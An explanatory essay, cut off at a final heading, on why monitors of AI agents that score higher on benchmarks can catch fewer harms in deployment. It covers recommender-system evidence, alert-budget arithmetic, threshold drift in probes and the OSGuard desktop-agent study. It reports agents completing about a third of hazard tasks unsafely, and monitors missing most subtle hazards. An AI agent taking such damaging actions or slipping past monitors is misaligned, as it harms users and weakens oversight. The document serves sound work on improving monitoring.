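# Why a monitor that scores better on a benchmark can make AI oversight worse in use

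## What recommender systems show about offline scores and live experiments

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order, such as hotels on a travel site or films on a streaming service. Companies often replace the models in these systems, and a new model usually has to pass two evaluations, first on recorded data and then on live users. Several large platforms have published how the results compare. Developers of AI monitors, the models and rules that score an AI system's behaviour for signs of harm, mostly have only the first kind of evaluation, so the experience with recommenders is a useful guide to how far to trust it.

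### How each evaluation works

Offline evaluation starts from a log of what people clicked, bought or rated. Developers fit the model to one part of the log, adjust its settings on a second and compute its score on a third. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) describe this as the usual sequence. The last step, they write, is a live trial, which most academic researchers have no platform to run.

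Offline scores measure different things, but all are computed from a log that the model's recommendations don't change. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far predicted ratings fall from real ones, so lower is better. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) measures how near the top of a ranked list the model places the items the person wanted. Each of those items earns 1/log₂(1 + position), which is 1 in first place and 0.5 in third, and dividing the total by that of a perfect ordering gives a score between 0 and 1. Recall@20 is the share of cases in which the item the person clicked next was among the model's top twenty.

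A live experiment, or A/B test, randomly assigns users to the current model (A) or the candidate (B) and runs both over the same days. Because the assignment is random, a difference in outcomes too large for chance must come from the model. The outcome can be anything the platform records, but companies mostly choose something close to revenue, such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy.

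Live experiments need a lot of traffic. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ in a rate p, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly 16p(1 − p)/δ² visitors. If 2% of visitors book a room and a new model would raise that to 2.02%, each group needs almost eight million visitors. If the new model is worse, half the visitors get worse recommendations until the test ends. Platforms therefore test few models live, and they use offline scores to choose which ones.

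### Booking.com's 23 pairs of models

The best-known evidence that offline scores can predict live results badly comes from the travel site Booking.com. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) drew on about 150 models in use there and examined 23 pairs, each made up of a new model and one that had already proved its value in a randomised test. Slides by Motohashi (2019), *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, reproduce the design, which plots the relative change in the offline score on one axis and the relative change in a business metric on the other. For models that classify, the offline score was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For models that order a list, it was mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the first right item.

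Most of the new models scored higher offline than the old ones, but the business gains did not track the scores. Data Science Central's *Surprise*, a commentary on the paper, gives the correlation between the two as −0.1. For 23 pairs, Fisher's standard approximation gives a 90% interval of about −0.44 to 0.26. A strong positive correlation is therefore unlikely, but the data would fit a weak positive one, none at all, or a moderate negative one. The result supports the claim that a higher score does not guarantee a benefit, though it is not evidence that raising the scores did damage.

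Some features of the data also pull the correlation towards zero. The pairs come from different products with different business metrics. Every old model was already good, so the new ones could differ only within a narrow range, and each live result has its own sampling error. Bernardi and colleagues warned, as Data Science Central notes, that their lessons may not fully apply outside the company. Their machine learning projects tended to return more than the company's other successful projects, but further gains in a model's offline score did not reliably increase business value.

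The simplest of their four explanations is saturation of value, the point at which a product has little left to gain from a better model. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) describes a Booking.com model that guesses whether a visitor is planning a family trip and reminds likely parents to enter the number of children. Once nearly every family gets the reminder, a model that finds the remaining few will score higher but bring in hardly any more bookings.

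A related problem is that a good new model mostly agrees with a good old one. Motohashi works through a case in which the old model is right for 80% of users, and the new one corrects half of the old model's errors but makes new errors for 5% of users. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the two models differ for only 15% of users, and a third of those users get a worse answer. Averaged over all users, the effect is only 15% as large as it is among the users for whom the models differ. Because the sample an A/B test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, the test needs about 44 times as many users, unless the analysis keeps only those for whom the models disagree.

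Bernardi and colleagues also suspect an "uncanny valley", in which people find very accurate predictions unsettling. Their example is a model that recommended destinations. This is the most speculative of the four explanations, and it applies only if users notice the prediction.

The remaining explanation is over-optimisation of a proxy. The outcome a company wants often happens too rarely or too late to train a model on, so developers use a proxy such as clicks. Clicks and bookings rise together only up to a point. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but having so many near-identical choices then made visitors less likely to book. Here the better score did come with a worse result, though the account gives no figures.

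Offline scores also leave out speed. A blog digest of the paper, also titled *150 successful machine learning models*, reports that when Booking.com added artificial delay to its service, about 30% more latency reduced conversion by about 0.5%. More accurate models often need more computation, so a model whose predictions would raise conversion by 0.3% could still lower it overall if it slowed the page by that much. Engineers at Booking.com therefore favour models with fewer parameters and, where they can, compute or store predictions in advance. In some experiments they also add a third group, for which the model does not run, to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the predictions.

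### Clicks and purchases at Airbnb and OTTO

The gap between a proxy and the goal also appears in later work. *OptiCover* (2026) describes a system at Airbnb that replaces the host's chosen cover photo with the one a model predicts guests will click most. The team collected clicks over a five-week exploration period and trained the model on home-page data. They then used it to choose photos on the search page as well, splitting visitors at random between the model's choice and the host's. They concluded from the search test that more engagement with the photos does not necessarily bring more bookings, though the change from the home page to search may explain part of the disappointing result. The team also tested a version that first narrows the photos to those that suit the guest's search.

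Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, measured such a trade-off at OTTO, an online retailer. They trained one model to predict both which item a shopper clicks next and whether the shopper will order it. A setting supplied with each request determines how much weight each task gets. For two weeks in 2024, they tested five values of this setting on five random groups of users. Each group received about 5.3 million impressions (an impression is one showing of a recommendation). Because the same model served every group, differences between the groups came from the setting and not from differences in how separate models were built.

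The offline scores were Recall@20 and a new metric called order density, which is the share of clicked items in the model's top twenty that shoppers went on to order.

| Offline score | Live result | Change in live result per 1% rise in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Clicks per impression | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Recall@20 | Purchases per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |
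| Order density | Purchases per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |

With higher recall, OTTO got 0.9% more clicks, each 0.2% less likely to end in a purchase, so purchases per impression rose by about 0.7%. A manager who tracked only purchases per click would have judged the change harmful, and one who tracked only clicks would have overestimated its benefit. Results can get worse at one step of a process while the overall result improves, so the live measure needs as much thought as the offline one.

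The experiment also shows that a well-chosen offline score can track a live result closely. However, it tested only five settings, which give five values of each score. The millions of impressions make the live averages precise but do not add any models to the comparison. OTTO's data cannot show whether Recall@20 would correctly rank two recommenders of different design.

### Where offline scores predict well

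In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) used Amazon data to compare 114 pairs of product-search rankers, drawn from 113 models. They tested the pairs live with interleaving, which merges two rankers' results into one list for the same shopper and needs much less traffic than an A/B test. They measured how many units people bought and found a significant difference in 101 of the pairs. For the offline comparison, they replayed about two million real queries and computed 36 variants of the common scores.

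The best variants picked the live winner in 97% of the 101 pairs (95% interval, 92% to 99%) and in 94% of all 114 pairs. Variants that used recorded purchases as the label did best, while those that used an estimated probability of purchase picked the winner in only 66% to 78% of the 101 pairs. Yet the probability variants were, if anything, slightly better at finding statistically significant differences between rankers, so a score can separate two models clearly and repeatedly and still favour the wrong one.

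An offline score can be good at identifying the better of two models but poor at predicting how much the business will gain, so Amazon's result and Booking.com's don't conflict. Wang and colleagues compared two models at a time within one product, and their best offline labels recorded nearly the same thing as the live measure. Bernardi and colleagues examined whether larger gains in score brought larger gains in business across many products, where the scores often measured the goal only indirectly.

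An offline score's value also depends on where the model sits in a larger system. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) plots offline scores against advertising revenue. Each model ran on at least 5% of live traffic, and each point represents one day. The link was generally closer for pre-ranking, which narrows a pool of candidate adverts, than for matching, which gathers that pool through several parallel routes. The proposed explanation is that a matching model's score stays strongly linked to revenue only if its route supplies most of the pool. When other routes supply much of it, improving one route changes less of what the user finally sees.

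Platforms can measure such gaps but have trouble explaining them, because they can't switch off real users' reactions. Krauth and colleagues used simulations, where they could. They tested eleven recommenders, from a plain popularity list to neural networks, in six artificial environments, most of them with 1,000 users and 1,700 items. The offline data were a random sample of ratings, which removed the bias that an earlier recommender introduces into real logs. After tuning, each recommender repeatedly suggested items to simulated users, received their ratings and retrained on all the data gathered so far.

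In all six environments, recommenders with better nDCG or RMSE tended to earn higher average ratings. Beyond a certain point, however, gains in nDCG did little to raise ratings. Krauth and colleagues conclude that pursuing small improvements in accuracy may be a poor use of effort where data are plentiful.

One exception was an environment where users liked a topic more each time they met it. The popularity list scored about as badly offline as random choice, but earned much higher ratings in use because it had pushed people towards a few topics. Average liking for two of them rose from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a five-point scale. When Krauth and colleagues held tastes fixed, the advantage over random choice vanished. The higher ratings don't settle whether a platform should count such a change in its users as a success. Another exception was a neural recommender called AutoRec, which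 began barely better than random but soon matched the best once it could train on ratings of its own suggestions. No score on the original data would have revealed either effect.

In a further experiment, the recommenders started with very little data, about one rating per user, and some of them suggested items partly at random in order to learn more. This exploration made predictions more accurate across all users and items. But for one of the two algorithms tested, it also lowered the ratings of the items people were shown, and more randomness lowered them further. The finding rests on a single run, and showing people random items presumably caused some of the drop.

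Part of the gap also comes from bad offline practice, some of which developers can fix without running live experiments. One algorithm in the simulations, LLORMA, looked mediocre offline but did well from its first live step. The offline procedure had trained it on 80,000 ratings, whereas the live version had 100,000. With the full set its nDCG rose to 0.948, so user behaviour did not cause the difference. Published comparisons have similar faults. Krauth and colleagues cite work by Dacrema and others, who found in 2019 that researchers split datasets inconsistently and compared new methods with badly tuned old ones. Jannach and Jugovac (2019), in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, reviewed field tests and saw open questions in how companies quantify business effects and in how academics assess algorithms.

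### When the live test picks the wrong model

A/B tests can also pick the wrong algorithm, and in some conditions they do so more often than offline methods. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) compared the two approaches on a pair of algorithms, A and B, where B was known to be better. In each of 10,000 trials, each method chose between them from a limited sample. The A/B method compared the average outcomes of two groups. The offline method reweighted logs from algorithm A alone to estimate how B would have done (inverse propensity weighting). When the algorithms' similarity was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, the A/B method was wrong in 27.49% of trials and the offline method in 9.05%. The A/B method also did worse at most other levels of similarity.

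This is surprising, because the A/B test gave the steadier estimate of each algorithm taken alone. The reason lies in the variance of a difference. If V̂A and V̂B are the two estimates, then

Var(V̂A − V̂B) = Var(V̂A) + Var(V̂B) − 2Cov(V̂A, V̂B).

The groups in an A/B test consist of different people, so the last term is zero. Good luck in group A can coincide with bad luck in group B, and such cases accounted for 20.26 of the 27.49 percentage points. The offline estimates for A and B come from the same logged visits, so an unusual batch of visits raises or lowers both, and most of the error cancels in the difference between them.

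This effect can be strong. In an invented example, two independent A/B estimates each have a standard deviation of 1, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Two offline estimates are each twice as noisy, with a standard deviation of 2, but have a correlation of 0.95. The variance of their difference is 4 + 4 − 7.6 = 0.4, for a standard deviation of about 0.6. The offline comparison is therefore more precise, even though each offline estimate is noisier.

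Konishi and colleagues use the idea to improve A/B tests. They introduce a hypothetical algorithm between A and B and estimate the difference between A and B in two steps, each on shared data. On real video-recommendation logs, their method matched the error rate of existing methods with half the test data.

None of this makes the ordinary offline score more reliable. An A/B average is unbiased, and its error shrinks as the sample grows. The offline method in the contest used logged outcomes and the known probability of each logged choice, information that a table of accuracy on labelled cases does not contain. The finding does affect how to read Booking.com's plot. When two models are nearly alike, the true difference is small and chance can easily reverse the sign of the measured difference, so some of the scatter among those 23 live results may come from noise in the live tests.

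### From clicks to harms

Much of this applies to monitors. A replacement monitor changes outcomes only where its verdict differs from the old one's, and in some of those cases the old verdict was right. If an agent has to wait for the monitor before each action, every harmless action is delayed too, and AUROC doesn't measure that delay. If a team already runs several checks, improving one may change little of what the whole system lets through, as with the advertisers who had parallel routes.

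The statistics carry over less well because serious harms from an AI agent should be rare, whereas shoppers click constantly and a website records every click. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in harm and a new monitor would halve that rate. By the same rule of thumb as before, an A/B test would need about 480,000 runs per group to detect the improvement, assuming someone notices every harm. If people discover only one harm in ten, the figure rises to 4.8 million, close to the number of impressions in each of OTTO's groups. A large provider might have that many runs, but a company using agents for its own work probably does not. The company would also have to investigate runs to count the harms, whereas OTTO could read purchases from a database.

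Mistakes also matter more in some settings than in others. Mavridis and colleagues point out that a bad film is easy to switch off, while a bad choice of hotel is much harder to undo, so Booking.com treats its recommendations with more care than a streaming service might. In a test of monitors, the group with the weaker monitor suffers whatever harm it misses. That is a reason to keep such tests small, but smaller tests are more likely to pick the wrong monitor.

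This leaves monitor developers in a weaker position than Amazon's search team. Wang and colleagues had 114 live comparisons to check their offline scores against, so they could say that the best scores pick the winner 97% of the time. Without a comparable set for monitors, a developer cannot know whether a given benchmark resembles Amazon's purchase labels or its purchase-probability labels, which looked just as discriminating and did much worse. A live proxy, such as the number of alerts that human reviewers confirm, could also mislead. That count is available daily and easy to tally, but a monitor could raise it by flagging many minor, easily recognised violations, much as the hotel model raised clicks. Those alerts could take up the reviewers' time while serious cases went through.

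## Thresholds, rare harms and limited review

Reviewers can read only so many alerts a day, and AUROC doesn't account for that limit. Most monitors give each case a score, and the team that deploys one chooses the threshold at which it raises an alert. AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a deployed monitor usually runs at one. The monitor with the higher AUROC can therefore find fewer harms at that threshold.

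### What AUROC averages

Lowering the threshold raises the catch rate, which is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. It also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) gives the definition as

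AUROC = ∫₀¹ ROC(u) du,

where *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) takes ROC(u) to be the best catch rate available at a false-alarm rate of u or less. AUROC is therefore the average catch rate when every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100% counts equally.

Half of the range that AUROC averages over consists of false-alarm rates above 50%, at which hardly anyone would run a monitor. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of the range, so a monitor that caught nothing at those rates would lose at most 0.001 of AUROC. If two monitors' ROC curves cross, the one with the higher AUROC can catch less at the false-alarm rate used in practice.

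### Why rare harms make false alarms costly

Reviewers care about precision, the share of flags that turn out to be harmful. Let c be the catch rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Out of N cases, the monitor flags cπN harmful ones and f(1 − π)N harmless ones, so

precision = cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π)).

When harms are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so more than half of the flags are correct only if the false-alarm rate f is below about cπ, the catch rate times the share of cases that are harmful. If one case in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 60% of harmful cases, the false-alarm rate would have to stay below about 0.006%.

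This problem arose in computer security long before AI agents existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting about ten records, for a base rate of 20 in 1,000,000. A detector that caught every intrusive record and falsely flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. Cutting the catch rate to 70% would lower precision only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2% even with perfect detection.

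Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor, and advised measuring them against the number of intrusions expected. The site was hypothetical, and Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. But the arithmetic holds for any detector of rare events. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* later proposed waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.

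### Two monitors and a thousand reviews

An invented example shows how a better AUROC can lead to a worse result. A company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its staff can review 1,000 flags. The company replaces monitor A with monitor B, which has the higher AUROC. Their curves pass through these points:

| False-alarm rate | A's catch rate | B's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
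| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.09% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.34% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B. On an ordinary plot, both curves rise almost vertically at the left edge, and B looks better nearly everywhere. A is better only at false-alarm rates below 0.34%, a range too narrow to see at that scale.

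The company's reviewers work inside that strip. What they find depends on the monitor and on its cutoff:

| Monitor and cutoff | Flags a day | Flags reviewed | Harms found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at its own cutoff | 960 | 960 | 60 |
| B at A's numerical cutoff | 5,080 | 1,000, chosen at random | 16 |
| B with its cutoff reset to 0.09% false alarms | 930 | 930 | 30 |

At A's old cutoff, B flags 80 of the 100 harmful actions, but also about 5,000 harmless ones. Staff can read only about a fifth of the flags, so they find about 16 of the 80 harmful actions. As a result, they catch 44 fewer harmful actions a day than they did with A. Raising the cutoff recovers 14 of those 44, and using the 70 spare reviews would recover about one more. The remaining losses come from the shape of B's curve, which changing the cutoff can't alter. Reading B's highest-scoring flags first would help about as much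 as raising the cutoff, if the scores differ enough to rank the flags.

With more reviewers, B would be the better choice for the company. The curves cross at about 3,400 flags a day, and a team that could read all 5,080 would find 80 harms with B and 60 with A. If the monitor blocked actions automatically, B at A's cutoff would stop 20 more harms than A but would also make 4,100 more needless blocks, or 205 for each extra harm stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harms are and how much a needless block disrupts the agent.

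B would also do better than A as the first stage of a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, where the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. The first stage did not refuse requests, so its false alarms mainly used extra computation. At a 10% false-alarm rate, B would catch 82% of harmful actions and A 64%.

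### Crossing curves in real monitors

Curves of this kind occur in practice. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested language models as classifiers, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. One task was hallucination detection, which means deciding whether an answer is faithful to the documents supplied with it. In seven of the ten models tested on this task, reasoning raised average AUROC but lowered the catch rate at 1% false alarms. Four of the seven were:

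| Model | AUROC without reasoning | AUROC with reasoning | Catch rate at 1% without reasoning | Catch rate at 1% with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B | 0.843 | 0.876 | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.889 | 0.906 | 51.0% | 32.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.889 | 0.921 | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| K2-Think | 0.903 | 0.934 | 54.4% | 53.3% |

For Lynx-8B, the two settings performed almost equally at 3% false alarms, and reasoning did better at 5%. A team that could tolerate 15% false alarms would gain about six percentage points from reasoning.

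Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to overconfidence. As a model reasons, its score tends to move towards 0 or 1, even when it is wrong. In one case, the model's estimated probability that a harmless input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. When mistakes score as high as correct flags, no threshold can remove the mistakes without also removing some correct flags.

In their safety classification results, reasoning raised a fine-tuned Llama model's accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but lowered its catch rate at 1% false alarms from 40.0% to 13.8%. AUROC also fell, from 0.884 to 0.855, so choosing by AUROC instead of accuracy would have given the better setting. On one set of questions about COVID-19, however, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's catch rate at 1% false alarms from 26.6% to 70.6%. All these results come from recorded data. They show that AUROC and accuracy can favour the wrong monitor for a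 given threshold, but they don't measure how many harms a team would miss by deploying it.

### Why a cutoff does not carry over

B's problems in the example began when it was given a cutoff chosen for A. Reusing a cutoff makes sense only if a given score means the same thing on both monitors. A monitor is calibrated if about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, squaring every score leaves AUROC unchanged but turns 0.7 into 0.49, so a cutoff of 0.5 misses cases it used to catch.

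The scale of a monitor's scores often reflects design choices that have little to do with risk. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, describes a monitor for image-and-text assistants. A setting called the temperature limits the monitor's log-odds to between −10 and 10, and doubling that setting would halve the range. In the safety tests by Chegini and colleagues, scores produced with reasoning clustered near 0 and 1, while scores produced without it fell more often between 0.3 and 0.7, so a cutoff of 0.9 would have very different effects on the two sets.

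Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on a test set in which half the cases are harmful, so that a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If one case in 10,000 is harmful in use and nothing else changes, the same score means odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. A team that knows both base rates can correct the scores, but even a perfectly calibrated monitor can flag more cases than reviewers can check. With a cutoff of 5%, two calibrated monitors flag only cases with at least a 5% chance of harm, but one may flag five times as many as the other.

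A cutoff can fail even if nobody changes the monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it watches, so updating that model changes the probe's inputs. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the probes and swapped in updated models. They made 18 comparisons across 16 public updates. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. On a million harmless prompts a day, that increase would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

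If an update adds the same amount to every score, the prompts stay in the same order, but more harmless ones score above the cutoff. If harmless prompts' scores follow a normal curve, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the share above the cutoff from 1% to 15%. Shire and Kim also needed the change in the scores' spread to explain their results.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in the first phase of the study and in two of nine in the second. In another second-phase comparison, it fell by at least half. The phases used different kinds of update and different input formats, so the study does not establish how often an ordinary update will change the rate this much. It does show that AUROC is a poor way to detect such changes, because none of the 18 probes counted as out of date under criteria based on AUROC.

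Shire and Kim's remedy needs no new labels. A team keeps a set of harmless prompts, scores them again after each update and moves the cutoff until the monitor flags the intended share of them. In the first phase, this brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons. Measuring the catch rate at the new cutoff still requires labelled harmful prompts.

A change in the traffic can have the same effect as a change in the model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose cutoffs on short prompts and tested the probes on very long ones. One design's false alarm rate rose from 1.12% on short harmless prompts to 82.14% on long ones. Another raised almost no false alarms on long prompts but missed 88% of long attacks. The false alarm rate of the probe they selected rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%, so a better design can prevent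 much of the problem.

A shadow run, in which the new monitor scores live traffic but nobody acts on its flags, exposes such surprises before they reach reviewers. Cunningham and colleagues set cutoffs for earlier versions of their system so that each flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a shadow run, the final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an older system. Because harms are rare, the flag rate is usually a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, and it can be measured without labels.

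### Alert burden in four health systems

Hospitals have measured alert burden at a larger scale than any published work on AI monitoring. Epic, a medical-records company, supplies a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. They compared the systems at whatever score cutoff caught 60% of sepsis cases.

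| Health system | AUROC | Share of visits with sepsis | Cutoff for a 60% catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon. The model falsely flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth and 12% in Oregon, but sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon, which more than offset the higher false positive rate. The cutoff ranged from 14 to 37 across sites on a scale of 0 to 100, even though every site had tuned the model on its own records.

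Precision per visit also understates how much work the alerts create for staff. The model rescored each patient every 15 minutes, and staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the number of alerts substantially, but precision stayed low. The choice between counting per action and counting per run matters in the same way for monitors of AI agents. If a monitor checks each of 200 actions in a run, with an independent 0.09% chance of a false alarm on each, it will interrupt about one harmless run in six.

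The study is also a case where the model with the higher AUROC was the better one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier outside tests of Epic's first version found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues found that the second version beat the first on every measure, at every threshold and at all four sites. When one model's ROC curve lies above another's throughout, that model has the higher AUROC and is better for any review budget, though it still needs its own cutoff. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

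### Scoring a monitor at its review budget

Developers can avoid much of this by scoring monitors at the threshold they will use. They can report partial AUROC, which measures the area under the curve only up to a chosen false-alarm rate, or the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate or a fixed number of flags. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), for instance, reports catch rates at 1%, 5% and 10% false alarms for detectors of malicious instructions hidden in a model's input.

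Those limits may still be far too loose. In the two-monitor example, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 10,000 false alarms a day for a team that can review 1,000 flags. B still has the higher partial AUROC up to 1%, with an average catch rate over that range of 64%, against 57% for A. With a limit of 0.5%, A is ahead by 55% to 48%. The clearest comparison is the catch rate at exactly 1,000 flags, which is 60% for A and 31% for B.

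Weighting false alarms heavily does not limit their number. Kramár and colleagues chose their cutoffs by minimising a weighted error that counted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the miss rate. In the example, ten times the false-alarm rate plus the miss rate is 0.41 for A and 0.25 for B at A's cutoff, so B has the lower error even though it raises 5,080 flags. B could be the right choice if each flag triggers an automatic response, but it is the wrong choice if a person has to read the flags.

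Some medical researchers therefore base the alert threshold on workload. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* ties the risk threshold to the share of patients for whom staff want alerts. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends working out how the best threshold changes with the beds and staff available. A monitoring team could likewise raise its cutoff at weekends if fewer reviewers are on duty.

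A fixed review budget removes the crossing-curve problem for the cases in the test set, but the result may not hold on other data. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* applied one model for predicting deaths in intensive care to several hospital databases, flagging the riskiest 10% of patients in each. The model identified 52% of the deaths in one database but only 34% in another.

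Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. At a true rate of 0.09%, a test set of 10,000 harmless cases would produce nine false alarms on average, but chance could plausibly make that anything from four to 17. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 false alarms, which requires more than 100,000 harmless cases. A benchmark with 1,000 harmless cases would produce about one false alarm, which is hardly enough to distinguish A's cutoff from one that doubles the reviewers' work.

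Even when the catch rate is measured exactly and at the right review budget, it counts every flagged harm as found. Reviewers can misjudge a flag, and may do so more often after hundreds of false alarms. Neither the catch rate nor a count of confirmed alerts reflects how serious each harm is.

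## Test cases, labels and inputs that differ from those met in use

A team that sets the right threshold can still be misled by the catch rate, which describes only the items in the test set. Each item has a case (what the agent did), a label (the correct verdict) and an input (what the monitor reads). If any of these differs in deployment, even an accurate test score can misrepresent how well the monitor works there.

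### Obvious and subtle dangers

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested monitors for agents that operate a desktop computer. They scored several monitors on 324 recorded actions and then ran the best one on a live agent. The monitor receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the agent's proposed next action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and blocks it in the last two cases. Human annotators labelled the actions from the same information.

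The best monitor, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a suitable prompt, gave the right label for 79.9% of the actions. Its accuracy depended heavily on where the actions came from:

| Where the actions came from | Actions | Accuracy of the best monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 49 | 100% |
| Proposals that belong to a different task | 112 | 83% |
| Proposals written to be subtly unsafe | 105 | 84% |
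| Runs with an added hazard | 58 | 50% |

For the two groups of proposals, the researchers paused an agent after a few steps and had a language model invent another task and its first action. For the runs with an added hazard, they kept the user's instruction but changed the files or settings on the computer so that an easy way to finish the task would do damage. In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history the agent should keep.

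Of the 58 actions from runs with a hazard, 31 were in fact fine, so a monitor that allowed everything would have scored 53%, slightly more than the best monitor did. The published scores also reveal what kind of mistakes it made. They include F1, which combines precision and catch rate for each label:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate).

The accuracy and F1 on each group match those of a monitor that labelled all 105 proposals written to be unsafe as unsafe and all 112 others as unrelated. In effect, the monitor sorted the actions by the request that produced them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had also generated both groups, which may have made them easier for it to recognise. The same arithmetic implies that, in the runs with a hazard, it let through about 24 of the 27 actions it should have blocked.

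Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then used this monitor to check the actions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 45 tasks with added hazards. When the monitor blocked an action, the agent received a short explanation and could propose another, but a third rejection in the same state ended the run.

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
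| Task completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Run halted | 0 | 2 (4.4%) |

Only three of the 45 runs ended differently with the monitor. One unsafe run became safe, another unsafe run was halted, and one safe run was halted. The fall in unsafe completions therefore comes from two runs. If the monitor had no effect and outcomes just varied between attempts, two such changes would go in the same direction half the time.

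The 50% score was a much better guide to this result than the 79.9%, because the 58 actions came from runs of the same tasks. But those actions made up only 18% of the benchmark. Because most of an agent's actions are ordinary, overall accuracy in use could even be higher than 79.9% while the monitor still missed nearly all the subtle hazards. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for each source of cases and giving most weight to results on the kind of harm they expect.

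OSGuard ran only one monitor live, so it can't show whether choosing a higher-scoring monitor makes oversight worse. GPT 5.1 scored 63.3% overall and 56.9% on the actions from runs with a hazard, where it did better than Gemini. But both monitors' scores on those actions have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the data don't show which monitor would have protected the agent better.

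OSGuard also tested DeAction, a monitor whose developers reported 84% accuracy on their own benchmark. With the same underlying model, DeAction scored 58% on OSGuard and caught only 21% of the unsafe actions. A plain prompt to that model scored 60% and caught 48%. DeAction did better than the plain prompt on actions from ordinary runs and much worse on proposals written to be unsafe, so which monitor scores higher can depend on the mix of cases.

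A developer can anticipate some of this by deliberately making the test data differ from the training data. In their work on probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues put long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and automatically generated attacks only in the test data, not in the data they used for training or setting cutoffs. Training on long prompts would have taken more than ten times the resources for similar results, so the team also used the test to check whether it could leave them out of training. They concluded that broad generalisation required diverse training data as well as a better probe design. Unlike a random split of one dataset, this kind of test covers some differences between training and use, but only those its designers thought of.

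### Judging a run before it ends

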